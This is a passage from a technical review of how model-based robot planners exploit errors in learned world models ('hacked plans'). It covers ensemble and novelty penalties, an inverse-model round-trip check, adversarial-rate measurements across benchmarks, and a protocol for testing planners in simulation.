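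Agrawal and colleagues measured both how often a planner succeeded and how much the model overrated the chosen plans. Retraining on executed plans did not reduce the overrating. Adversarial training reduced it, and the planner succeeded more often, but this method does not add failures to the training data, and they tested the planner's success in simulation. Zhao and colleagues leave robot control to future work. No study seems to have added failures to a forward model's training data, confirmed that the model predicts failure better, and then shown that the same planner succeeds more often on a real system.

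The best reason to expect that adding failures will help is still Tian and colleagues' Wall experiment, in which correcting the labels more than doubled the same planner's success. But that experiment added no failures to the training data, and it was run in a simulator.

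## Recognising a hacked plan before it is executed

Even a model trained on many failures will overrate some plans, so engineers want a warning before the robot moves. At that point the plan's true performance is unknown, but the planner has the planned actions, the predicted states and the training data, and it can run other models on the same plan.

A planner can use a warning score u in two ways. It can compute the score once, for the finished plan, and refuse to act if the score is too high. Or it can add the score to the cost of every candidate during the search:

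penalised cost = predicted cost + λ · u

The weight λ sets how much predicted progress the planner gives up to avoid a suspicious plan. Most published methods add the score during the search, so that the planner looks for a better plan instead of stopping. But the search then optimises against the score as well.

### Disagreement between models

A common way to get a warning is to use an ensemble, a set of forward models trained separately on the same task. The models learn nearly the same thing where data are plentiful but tend to extrapolate differently where data are scarce. A wide spread in their predictions therefore suggests that the plan has entered situations the training data barely cover.

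*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) made this approach popular under the name PETS. Each network in PETS outputs a probability distribution over next states. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) describes how the planner scores an action sequence. The planner starts many imagined copies of the current state, called particles, draws a next state for each from the networks' distributions, repeats this up to the horizon, and averages the reward. On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS needed 1/8 as much data as one leading method that learns without a model, and 1/125 as much as another.

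Averaging the networks' predictions is only mildly cautious. Suppose four of five networks predict a 100% chance that plan A will succeed and the fifth predicts 0%, while all five predict 75% for plan B. Plan A averages 80%, so the planner chooses it, even if the fifth network is right. A more pessimistic planner would lower plan A's score because the networks disagree about it.

*Dream-MPC*, a current planner, penalises disagreement within an ensemble of value functions, which estimate all later reward. The penalty at each step is 0.01 times the mean of their estimates times their standard deviation. This can flag an action whose value is uncertain. But all the value functions evaluate states predicted by a single forward model, so their disagreement doesn't show whether those predictions are correct.

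### Penalised rewards

Two methods from 2020 turned pessimism into a guarantee. Both train a policy from a fixed set of recordings, with no chance to correct the model later. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u must be at least as large as the model's total variation error for that state and action. If it is, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then λ = γ/(1 − γ) is large enough that no policy scores higher in the penalised model than in reality. The planner might still choose a mediocre policy.

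For γ = 0.9, λ is 9. If a push always tips the box but the model predicts with probability 1 that the box slides, the error is 1 and the penalty is 9, almost as much as the 10 a perfect policy can earn. An accurate u would therefore rule out nearly any hacked plan.

However, u must bound an error that nobody can measure without data. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) states that MOPO in practice uses the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state. This measures the noise each network predicts in the outcome, not how much the networks disagree. In the box example, the recorded pushes have no noise, so each network would learn a tiny spread, and nothing in the data would make it predict a larger one at 9 cm. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they estimate the error with heuristics,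 so the guarantee doesn't cover the program they ran.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, draw a hard line instead. They divide all pairs of state and action into known and unknown. In the modified model, an unknown action leads to a state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which costs κ at every step. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, being in HALT is worth −10. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the practical test, in which an action counts as unknown if

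max over i, j of ‖ f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a) ‖ > threshold

where f_i and f_j are the next states that two members of the ensemble predict.

The hard line also blocks some good plans. Kidambi and colleagues point out that the detector marks an action as unknown whenever the model's accuracy can't be guaranteed, even though the model may be accurate for that action. Yu and colleagues prefer their softer penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky actions before returning to familiar ground. Even so, pessimism worked well on the benchmarks of the time. MOReL had the best result on 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, compared with 5 for the best earlier algorithm, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls MOReL the canonical method of its kind.

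### Errors that every copy shares

Disagreement reveals only the part of the error that differs between copies. Write the prediction of copy i as

prediction_i = truth + shared error + own error_i

Subtracting one copy's prediction from another's cancels the shared error, however large it is.

The box is an extreme case. If five models each fit a straight line to the recorded pushes, they all find the same line and predict that a push at 9 cm moves the box 13.6 cm. They agree exactly, but the box tips. Neural networks would probably differ somewhat at 9 cm, because they have no recordings there to constrain their predictions. But copies with the same design and training can extrapolate in similar ways, and the LeWM copies that Lu and colleagues averaged shared most of the relevant error.

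Penalising disagreement between copies of the model can also make their shared errors matter more, because it pushes the search away from plans on which the copies differ. The overrated plans that remain are those that every copy overrates.

Faulty recordings can also give every model in an ensemble the same error, as the wrong position labels on Wall may have done. Tian and colleagues ran a CEM search there that penalised disagreement within an ensemble of the released predictor and four retrained ones, and success rose from 0.39 to 0.61. That is a surprisingly large gain if all five learned from the same wrong labels. One possible reason is that the hacked plans use actions larger than those in the training data, where the models can disagree for reasons unrelated to the labels. The shared error may explain why the ensemble still did much worse than a single model with corrected labels,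 which reached 0.82, but nobody has tested this.

### Closeness to the training data

One can also check whether a plan resembles anything in the recordings, instead of comparing models. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) give an early demonstration on a simulated chemical reactor in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*. The task was to raise the reactor's output from 100 to 130 kmol per hour by adjusting three valves. They trained a forward model on about half a million steps of ordinary operation and used gradients to optimise a plan for the next 30 hours. The plan moved the valves abruptly. The model predicted a good result, but in the simulator the process behaved very differently and exceeded the pressure limit.

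Boney and colleagues also tracked the predicted and true returns during a search on half-cheetah. The predicted return stayed high while the true return fell. The effect was strong with a gradient-based planner and weaker, but still noticeable, with CEM. They found no such gap on a simple cart-pole task, where each action is a single number.

Their remedy is a denoising autoencoder, a network g that learns to remove artificial noise from short stretches x of recorded states and actions. If a stretch of a plan looks familiar, g hardly changes it. If it looks unfamiliar, g moves it towards the recordings, and the size of the change becomes the penalty:

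penalty = α · ‖ g(x) − x ‖²

With this penalty, the reactor reached its targets in about ten hours, faster than under a set of hand-designed controllers, and the predicted course stayed close to the real one. On half-cheetah they tried the penalty with models from PETS. The numbers are average returns:

| Planner | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 ± 2,865 | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
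| Gradient-based | Failed completely | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

The gain for CEM is smaller than the spread between runs. The gradient-based result is much clearer. It also shows that a planner can exploit an ensemble, since every PETS model is an ensemble.

When Boney and colleagues let an agent learn from scratch with the penalty, it found a good running gait within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten, and PETS eventually overtook it. They suspect that the penalty discouraged exploration. In theory, the penalty can also miss some unfamiliar plans. An ideal denoiser moves its input in proportion to the slope of the log data density, and that slope is zero at a peak but also exactly midway between two equal peaks. If the recordings contain steps with the left foot and steps with the right, a plan halfway between them could get a low penalty and fail.

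Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, brought the idea to DINO-WM. They train a variational autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the same images as the forward model. It reconstructs unfamiliar states badly, so they add its error on every predicted state to CEM's cost:

cost = ‖ ẑ_T − z_g ‖² + w · Σ reconstruction error of ẑ_t

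Jing and Boularias deliberately used small training sets of 100 to 1,000 trajectories. Adding the penalty reduced the distance between the final and the desired arrangement from 1.39 to 1.01 for a rope, from 9.2 to 5.4 for a cloth, and from 0.39 to 0.36 for a pile of grains. Each figure averages only five scenes, and the penalized results use the weight w that worked best on each task. With half the best weight, the grains ended up further from the goal than with no penalty. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the method is biased against states it hasn't seen, including good ones.

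### Why a hacked plan looks normal

Novelty scores assume that a bad plan leads to a strange prediction. Tian and colleagues tested this on plans from CEM. They took problems that the search had solved in some round and compared the later plans that still worked with the later plans that failed. The table gives the AUROC of each score:

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
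| Distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training state | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The scores in the first three rows use only the prediction and range from 0.46 to 0.63, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. The 0.56 and 0.63 are biased upward because Tian and colleagues picked the best of several scores for each model.

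CEM selects the actions whose predicted ending looks most like the goal image. Since a goal image is an ordinary picture of the scene, the predicted ending looks ordinary whether or not the plan works. When a plan fails, its predicted ending shows something that could easily happen, but not after those actions. On Wall, the predicted endings of all but one of the failing plans were as close to the training data as a real frame is, and on Cube this was true of 95%.

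The planned actions are a little more useful for recognising hacked plans on Wall, where those plans use movements that are too large. Clipping actions to the training range would work perfectly for the invented box, because the recorded pushes stop at 5 cm and the robot could never choose a 9 cm push. Clipping can't catch plans like those on Cube, which fail even though each action is ordinary.

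Hansen and Wang reach a much more optimistic conclusion, that hallucination is predictable. They trained a large model that generates each frame by gradually removing noise, and computed three scores from it:

- how much a predicted frame changes when the system turns it into an image and encodes it again
- how much the model's guess still shifts during the last steps of noise removal
- how much the prediction varies when the model starts from different random noise

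Dividing each of the three scores by the usual amount of motion in the scene corrects for busy scenes, which raise all three. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each score's correlation with the actual prediction error had a magnitude of about 0.80. The scores detected predictions that ignore the action or drift badly with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94.

These results don't contradict Tian and colleagues, since Hansen and Wang scored recorded sequences rather than plans that a search had optimised. Some of the accuracy also comes from the amount of motion, which alone detected drift with an AUROC of 0.93, about as good as the proposed scores. Two of the three scores need a model that generates from noise, which DINO-WM and LeWM don't do.

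Hansen and Wang also use the first score in reverse, to collect training data. They use CEM to search for the plan with the highest score, execute it, and train on the result. On ten new tasks, 50 such trajectories per task raised the average planning score from 0.28 to 0.33. Training on random actions gave 0.23, and training on expert actions gave 0.36. A score that is too weak to certify a plan may still help decide which data to collect.

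### Reading the actions back

A plan contains something that a picture doesn't, namely the actions that are supposed to produce it. Tian and colleagues use this in what they call a round-trip check:

1. Take pairs of consecutive real frames from the training data and encode them. Train a small network, an inverse model, to work out from each pair which movement connects them.
2. During the search, run each candidate plan through the forward model as usual.
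3. Give every pair of neighbouring predicted states to the inverse model, which estimates the movement between them.
4. Compare this estimate with the movement that the plan contains, and average the squared differences into a mismatch r.
5. Add the mismatch to the predicted cost, then keep the 30 cheapest candidates as before.

The full cost of a plan is

penalised cost = predicted cost + β · (σ_cost / σ_r) · r

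where σ_cost and σ_r are the standard deviations of the two quantities among the current candidates. Dividing by σ_r puts the mismatch on the same scale as the cost, which leaves β as the only setting to choose.

On Wall, for instance, a hacked plan contains large movements, but its predicted states show the agent travelling less far than those movements would take it. The inverse model, trained on real frames, infers smaller movements from the predicted states, so its estimates don't match the plan.

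The penalty only has to outweigh a hacked plan's false advantage in predicted cost, and doesn't have to identify every hacked plan. Suppose a hacked plan has a predicted cost of 1 and a mismatch of 5, while a working plan has a predicted cost of 3 and a mismatch of 1. The planner chooses the working plan once the total weight on r exceeds 2/4, or 0.5.

### Why only the sum of a block

DINO-WM and LeWM predict one state for every block of five actions, so the inverse model receives only the states before and after each block. These two states determine the agent's total movement but not the individual actions. An agent that ends up 5 units to the right may have moved 1 unit five times, or 5 units once and then stood still.

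Tian and colleagues confirmed this on TwoRoom. A network that predicted the sum of the five actions in each block explained 96% of the sum's variance on held-out data. A network that predicted the five actions separately did slightly worse than always guessing their average, and a much larger network trained for longer hardly improved on that.

Comparing single actions therefore penalises plans for no good reason. Suppose the plan is (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the inverse model's best guess is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The sums agree, but the squared differences add up to 16 + 4 = 20. A plan of five equal steps gets no penalty, although it leads to the same place. For a block of k actions, the squared error splits exactly into two parts:

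‖ guess − plan ‖² = (difference of the sums)² / k + ‖ difference in how the sum is divided ‖²

The formula is for actions described by a single number. If an action has several numbers, the first part is a sum over them. The round-trip check keeps the first part and drops the second.

The main difference from an earlier method, *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026), is that *ACID* compares actions one by one. It had already added an inverse model's mismatch to the planning cost, with a weight that adapts to scale. *ACID* reports better planning with four world models on six tasks, and the same accuracy as the ordinary planner with much less computation. If a model predicts one state per action, the two methods have the same target.

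### Results, and where the check does harm

Tian and colleagues compared both targets with the same network and training data, using the weights that Seo and colleagues report for the single-action version. The numbers are success rates:

| Planner | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom | Wall, replanning | Cube, replanning | TwoRoom, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
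| CEM, single actions | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| CEM, block sums | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Without replanning, the round-trip check nearly doubles success on Wall and clearly beats the ensemble's 0.61. It also adds little computation. Training the inverse model takes less than five minutes for Wall and a quarter of an hour for Cube, and the check slows planning by at most 3.1%, whereas an ensemble has to run several forward models. With replanning, the advantage on Wall almost disappears because the released settings stop each search before the plans get worse. On Cube, the check still raises success from 0.70 to 0.81.

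The comparison does not test the released version of ACID, which uses a different kind of inverse model. Tian and colleagues argue that this difference shouldn't matter, because no network can recover what the two states do not determine.

Results with other planners and tasks are more mixed:

| Model, task and planner | Alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 0.56 | 0.94 |
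| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| LeWM, Cube, MPPI | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM, Reacher, CEM | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, MPPI | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| DINO-WM, PushT, CEM | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze, CEM | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT, CEM | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The gain on Reacher is small, probably because its actions are joint torques, and the sum of five torques doesn't determine where the arm goes. In the last four rows, the planner rarely lost a problem it had solved, so there was little to repair. Tian and colleagues advise leaving such planners unchanged.

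The penalty's scaling may explain why it can do harm there. With β = 1, the mismatch always varies as much between candidates as the predicted cost does. If all the candidates match their predictions well, the formula magnifies tiny, meaningless differences until they count as much as progress towards the goal.

Tian and colleagues tested the novelty scores as detectors but, unlike Jing and Boularias, didn't add them to the planning cost. They tested the mismatch only as a penalty and don't report an AUROC for it. Their experiments show that the penalty improves some planners, but not that the mismatch predicts whether a given finished plan will fail.

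### Wrong predictions that match their actions

A wrong prediction can pass the round trip. The forward model predicts that a push at height h moves the box 10 + 0.4h cm. An inverse model trained on the same recordings learns the inverse, h = (distance − 10)/0.4. Given a predicted distance of 13.6 cm, it returns a height of 9 cm, which matches the planned push, so the mismatch is zero even though the push tips the box.

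In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) used held-out recordings to test whether they could separate the more accurate predictions of the released DINO-WM model for Wall from the less accurate ones. The error of an inverse model had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. They explain that the forward model receives the action as input, so even its wrong predictions usually fit that action. Another score, which measures whether any action could lead from the current state to the predicted one, had an AUROC of 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on PointMaze.

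An inverse model was useless on Wall in one study and nearly doubled success there in another, probably because the studies used different kinds of actions. Alrasheed and colleagues used recorded actions and split the predictions at the median error, so half of them counted as wrong however small their errors were. Tian and colleagues looked at actions that a search had pushed to extremes, where the forward model's mistake about distance is large. The reachability score ignores the action, so it can't detect when a different action would have produced the predicted state. Nobody has tested the score on plans found by a search.

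In other systems, the match between actions and states is more informative. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) studies world action models, which generate a robot's actions and the resulting states together. It finds that this match helps diagnose unreliable predictions, and that using it to choose among candidates raises success on two simulated benchmarks without extra training.

### Can a search learn to satisfy a check?

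Once a check is part of the planner's objective, the search favours plans that pass it, including plans that pass by mistake. Boney and colleagues raised this worry about their own method in 2019, noting that a network that guards against errors in the forward model has errors of its own, which the planner can also exploit. They argued that a denoising autoencoder avoids the problem because it learns the slope of the data density directly. That argument applies when a planner uses the network's output as a slope, but in their experiments they added the penalty to the objective in the ordinary way, so the argument doesn't fully cover what they tested. Still, their gradient-based planner, which should be good at finding such errors, performed well with the penalty.

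The closest thing to evidence that a planner can defeat a check by searching longer comes from Tian and colleagues. When they doubled the number of search rounds, success with the round-trip check fell from 0.76 to 0.65 on Wall, but rose from 0.79 to 0.82 on Cube and hardly changed on TwoRoom. CEM without the check dropped by the same amount on Wall, from 0.39 to 0.28. The longer search with the check may have found plans that are wrong but consistent with their own predictions, or a low predicted cost may have outweighed a mismatch that was still visible. Tian and colleagues don't report the mismatch of the failing plans, which would distinguish these two explanations.

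A forward model could also learn to satisfy a check during training. Some groups train it together with the inverse model so that predictions preserve the effect of each action. The forward model could then lower its loss by recording the action in features that real images never use, and the inverse model would recover the action perfectly even if the predicted scene were wrong. To prevent this, *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) uses a single inverse model for real and predicted states, so the action has to appear in the same form in both. *FICReg* trains the inverse model on real transitions and then freezes it. The round-trip check avoids the problem because its forward model is already fixed, so the planner can vary only the actions.

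## Measuring how often a planner ends in a hacked plan

No warning score reliably identifies a hacked plan before the robot moves, but a team can measure how often a planner returns one by executing its plans on test problems and comparing the results with the predictions. Nearly all of this work happens in simulators, where a failed plan breaks nothing and every run can start from the same state.

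### The gap between predicted and real return

The most direct measurement is

gap = predicted return − real return

For planners that use a goal image, the equivalent gap is the true cost minus the predicted cost. A positive gap means the model overrated the plan.

*Dream-MPC* reports this gap for Acrobot Swingup, in which a two-link pendulum has to swing itself upright. The gap was small over 30 test episodes, which suggests the planner did little to exploit the model. The short horizon and replanning at every step may explain this result. The models for other tasks may be less accurate.

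A large gap doesn't prove exploitation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares several planners that use the same learned models. At a horizon of 10 steps, all the planners overrated their plans by almost the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19. Much of this gap probably comes from the learned estimate of later reward, which is deliberately trained to favour the better outcomes in the data. The paper therefore looks at differences between planners, and finds no evidence that adding gradients to a sampling planner increases exploitation.

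Comparing planners can't reveal an error that all of them exploit. A better baseline is a plan chosen without the model. In the Metaworld tests by Jia and colleagues, the true cost of CEM's best-rated plan was higher than predicted on 94 of 112 tasks. For the most similar excerpt from the recordings, this happened on only 16 tasks. But CEM's plan worked on 26 of those 94 tasks, so a higher cost than predicted doesn't show that a particular plan fails.

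Replanning also complicates the measurement, because the model predicts the return of one plan, while the robot's actual return depends partly on later plans.

### Problems solved and then lost

Tian and colleagues count failures instead. They run the planner once on each problem, save its plan after every search round, and execute each saved plan from the original starting situation. A problem counts as solved if the plan from any round works, and as lost if the final plan then fails. The adversarial rate is

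adversarial rate = problems lost / problems solved at some round

On Wall with DINO-WM, CEM had a working plan in at least one round for 122 of 148 problems. Its final plan failed on 64 of those, so the adversarial rate is 64/122, or 52%. The final plan worked on the other 58, so the success rate is 58/148, or 39%. CEM never found a working plan for the remaining 26 problems. It failed 90 problems in total, and in 71% of them it had found a working plan and dropped it, which the success rate alone doesn't show.

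The rate varies widely over the thirteen combinations they tested:

| Task | Planner and model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost, of those solved at some round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
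| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Seven planners lose 14% or more of the problems they solve, and Tian and colleagues conclude that these need repair. The other six lose at most 8%. The division between the groups is uncertain, because chance could explain the difference at the boundary between 15 problems lost out of 104 and 15 out of 178. The rate is still useful for deciding where to intervene, since its rank correlation with the benefit of the round-trip check was 0.85 across 14 settings.

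A planner can have a low rate and still fail often. JEPA-WM's planner loses only 6% of its solved problems on PushT, but its final plans fail a third of the time. The rate can also fall while performance gets worse. On TwoRoom, clipping actions cut the rate from 7% to 1% but also lowered success.

The rate also misses any search that never had a working plan. In the invented box example, a planner might prefer the push at 9 cm in every round. All its plans would be hacked, but the problem would never count as solved, so it wouldn't affect the rate.

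Some losses may have little to do with hacking. A plan that ends barely within the allowed distance of the target counts as a success, and a nearly identical plan in the next round may end just outside it. Thirty rounds give many chances for such a lucky success, so it helps to check whether the true cost rose substantially when the problem was lost.

### Scoring a plan known to work

For problems that the search never solved, the adversarial rate can't show whether the planner missed the good plans or rated them too low. Jia and colleagues distinguish the two with a known solution:

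1. Take a short stretch of a recorded demonstration, replay its actions in the simulator, and use the final image as the goal. The recorded actions are then a known solution.
2. Run the planner on this goal without giving it the solution.
3. If its plan fails, compute the predicted cost of the known solution with the planner's own model and cost function.
4. Compare this with the lowest predicted cost among the candidates that the search tried.

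If the known solution has a lower predicted cost than every candidate the planner tried, the planner would have chosen it had it found it, so this is a search failure. Otherwise, a candidate that doesn't work had a predicted cost at least as low as the known solution's, which is a scoring failure. In one PushT problem, the known solution had a predicted cost of 0.091, while the best recorded candidate from CEM had 0.33. The model would have ranked the known solution first, but CEM never sampled it.

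| Task and model | CEM failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall, DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa, DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa, V-JEPA 2 | 10 | 0 |

Jia and colleagues checked the labels by executing 900 recorded candidates for each of 64 PushT problems. CEM had failed on 20 of these problems. No candidate worked on the 17 labelled as search failures, while at least one worked on each of the three labelled as scoring failures.

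They also deliberately degraded the model by running DINO-WM's predictor at lower numerical precision on PushT. Scoring failures rose from 22% of all failures at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. The task and the planner stayed the same, so the probe responds to model error. JEPA-WM was less affected, but its share also reached 100% at 3 bits.

A longer search might not fix a search failure, and in a scoring failure the search may also have missed a better plan. The labels are also useful only when a single plan can reach the goal. Metaworld's official test puts the goal 100 steps ahead, but each plan covers only 30. The first 30 steps of the expert's solution didn't have the lowest predicted cost in any of the 44 failures on that test. This is weak evidence about the model, because no 30-step plan could reach the goal.

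The two Wall results seem to conflict. Jia and colleagues attribute most of DINO-WM's failures there to search, while Tian and colleagues find that CEM dropped a working plan in most of its failures. But plans were six model steps long in one study and five in the other, and the planners kept 10 or 30 candidates per round. One test also compares the search with an outside solution, while the other compares it with its own earlier plans. Each finding about DINO-WM on Wall therefore applies only to the configuration tested.

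### The same cost on real outcomes

A scoring failure can come from a wrong prediction or from a poor cost function. To find out which, one can execute the plans and apply the same cost function to the real outcomes.

On Metaworld, this comparison gives clear evidence that the fault lies in the predictions. DINO-WM's cost separates successful plans from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.94 when applied to real outcomes, but 0.54, close to chance, when applied to predicted outcomes. Jia and colleagues also compared 450 pairs of plans, each with one plan that worked and one that failed at the same task. The working plan had the lower cost in 98% of pairs on real outcomes but in only 25% on predicted outcomes. The second figure is below 50% because many of the failed plans came from CEM, which had selected them for their low predicted cost.

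*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* makes a similar comparison for LeWM. It takes 300 candidates from CEM's last round and measures how well their costs rank them by physical distance from the goal:

| Task | Rank correlation, predicted outcomes | Rank correlation, real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| PushT | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Cube | Near 0 | Near 0 |

Better predictions would fix almost the whole ranking on Reacher, but they wouldn't help on Cube, because the distance between image features is almost unrelated to how close each of these candidates leaves the cube to its target. Some of the 25 Cube problems that CEM lost may therefore be failures of the objective instead of hacked plans.

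In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) executed 64 candidates from the last round of a small CEM search with JEPA-WM. They scored the planner's choice from 0 (always choosing the best candidate) to 1 (choosing at random). Replacing predicted outcomes with real ones lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.06 on PointMaze, but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on PushT. The cost function therefore seems to be the main limit for JEPA-WM on PushT.

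### Planning with the true dynamics

A hacked plan requires a wrong prediction, so if a team replaces the learned model with the real dynamics and runs the same search, any failures that remain have another cause.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, did this with LeWM's planner. The simulator determined where each candidate led, while the image encoder, the cost function, the size of the search and the replanning schedule stayed the same. Each success rate comes from 600 episodes:

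| Task | Success, learned model | Success, true dynamics | Failures with true dynamics | Of these, no working candidate in either logged search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% | 139 | 127 |
| TwoRoom | 87.7% | 85.5% | 87 | 86 |

With perfect predictions, the planner still failed nearly a quarter of the Cube episodes and did no better on TwoRoom. In almost all of these failures, CEM had not tried any plan that would have reached the goal, which a more accurate model can't fix.

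In the box-pushing experiment by Thakkar and colleagues, replacing a learned model with the true simulator raised the success rate from 0% to 100%.

The difference between the two success rates is a net figure, because model errors can ruin some searches and help others. The similar results on TwoRoom therefore don't show that hacked plans never occur there. Gao and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two tasks and this search budget. They left out PushT because of a problem with its simulator physics. The method also needs a fast simulator, because a search with 9,000 candidates of 25 actions each takes 225,000 simulator steps.

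### Why prediction error is a poor guide

All of these tests take more work than computing a model's prediction error on held-out recordings. But this error tracks planning success poorly.

Maes and colleagues ran LeWM's planner on PushT in four settings, from familiar training data to random movement with altered colours and shapes. They recorded the prediction error for 256 trajectories in each setting. The error rose as the settings became less familiar, but within each setting the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

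A model can have very low prediction error and still be useless for planning. If an encoder gives every image the same features, the next features are trivial to predict, but all plans get the same score. LeWM's training includes a term that prevents this. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* reports that removing the term reduced prediction error by four orders of magnitude, while planning success fell on every task.

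Healthy models show a milder version of the problem. Tian and colleagues re-estimated some internal statistics of the released TwoRoom model, which cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate went from 7% to 10%. The validation loss can also be misleading. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, a normalisation layer inflated it by a factor of up to 300, which made three training runs seem to be failing when their training loss was flat or falling.

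One reason for the mismatch is that much of the error is common to all candidate plans and often matters less for the choice between them. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* split the error into a common part and a part that differs between candidates. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the differing part improved the ranking of plans more than correcting only the common part.

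Another reason is that the features may not measure distance well. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a model that predicts well and encodes position almost perfectly. But the planner's objective stops distinguishing between states more than about 80 units apart, and beyond about 120 units it ranks them in the wrong order. Among the models in that study, the one with the lowest prediction loss had features less suited to planning.

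Held-out data also differ from the plans that a search proposes. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) shows how much this can matter for a related component, a learned reward model. For a drawer task, the reward model had an accuracy of 0.88 on held-out data, but its correlation with the true reward was only 0.07 on the planner's proposals. For a hopping robot, the correlation was only 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the proposals. Results on recorded data therefore don't establish whether a model is suitable for planning.

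### What replanning hides

Success rates can hide failed plans, because most benchmarks allow the robot to replan. If half of all plans fail but every failure leaves the task achievable, a robot with two independent attempts succeeds 75% of the time, and one with four succeeds 94%.

Zhang and Li measured success with and without replanning for JEPA-WM:

| Task | Candidates per search | One plan | With replanning |
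|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 320 | 62% | 90% |
| PointMaze | 9,000 | 77% | 91% |
| Wall | 9,000 | 74% | 88% |
| PushT | 9,000 | 67% | 68% |

With replanning, the two PointMaze planners look equally good, although one fails on 38% of single plans and the other on 23%. After the larger PointMaze search, the candidate the model rated best worked 76% of the time, and a random candidate from the final round worked 77% of the time. The model's final choice was therefore no better than a random one, which the success rate alone does not show.

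Some planners still fail often when they replan from real observations. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compares such replanning with planning a whole episode from the model's own predictions. Replanning raised the success rate only from 23% to 30% with a five-step horizon, and from 36% to 52% with a 30-step horizon.

A robot that replans also rarely reaches the predicted state that its planner scores. Suppose the planner scores the state predicted after 25 actions, but the robot executes only the first five before the planner searches again. Plans that approach the goal late can score highest in every search, so the robot may keep executing only their slow beginnings and fail even if every prediction is correct.

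In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found this problem in planners similar to LeWM's. They repaired planning on PushT and TwoRoom by scoring the predicted state at the end of the part of the plan that the robot executes. On a harder navigation task with a distant door, planning with the best cost function based on the model's features succeeded only 26.5% of the time, while a planner that used waypoints and a local controller succeeded 79% to 93% of the time. A team that looked only at the low success rate might have blamed the model.

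### A protocol for testing a planner

The following steps combine these measurements for a planner like CEM. The numbers assume 50 test problems, 30 search rounds and a simulator.

1. Create the test problems by replaying recorded actions that fit within the planner's horizon. This costs little if recordings exist, and it gives every problem a known solution. It can't detect failures on goals unlike the recordings, such as moving the box 13.6 cm. Use the same goals for every model. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, changing only how the goals were constructed moved one model's success from 84% to 8%.

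2. Run one full search per problem and execute the plan from every round. This takes 1,500 executions and gives both the success rate of single plans and the adversarial rate. It can't detect hacking on a problem where no round produced a working plan. Executing only every fifth round reduces the number to 300 but misses plans that worked briefly, so the rate will tend to come out too low.

3. For each failed final plan, compare the predicted cost with the true cost. The execution has already happened, so this requires only encoding one more image. A low predicted cost and a high true cost indicate a hacked plan. The result depends on where the team draws the line between low and high, which it can base on the costs of plans that worked. In a noisy environment, the team has to repeat each run.

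4. Score the known solution for each failure. This takes one extra prediction per problem and separates search failures from scoring failures. It can't show whether a larger search would find the solution.
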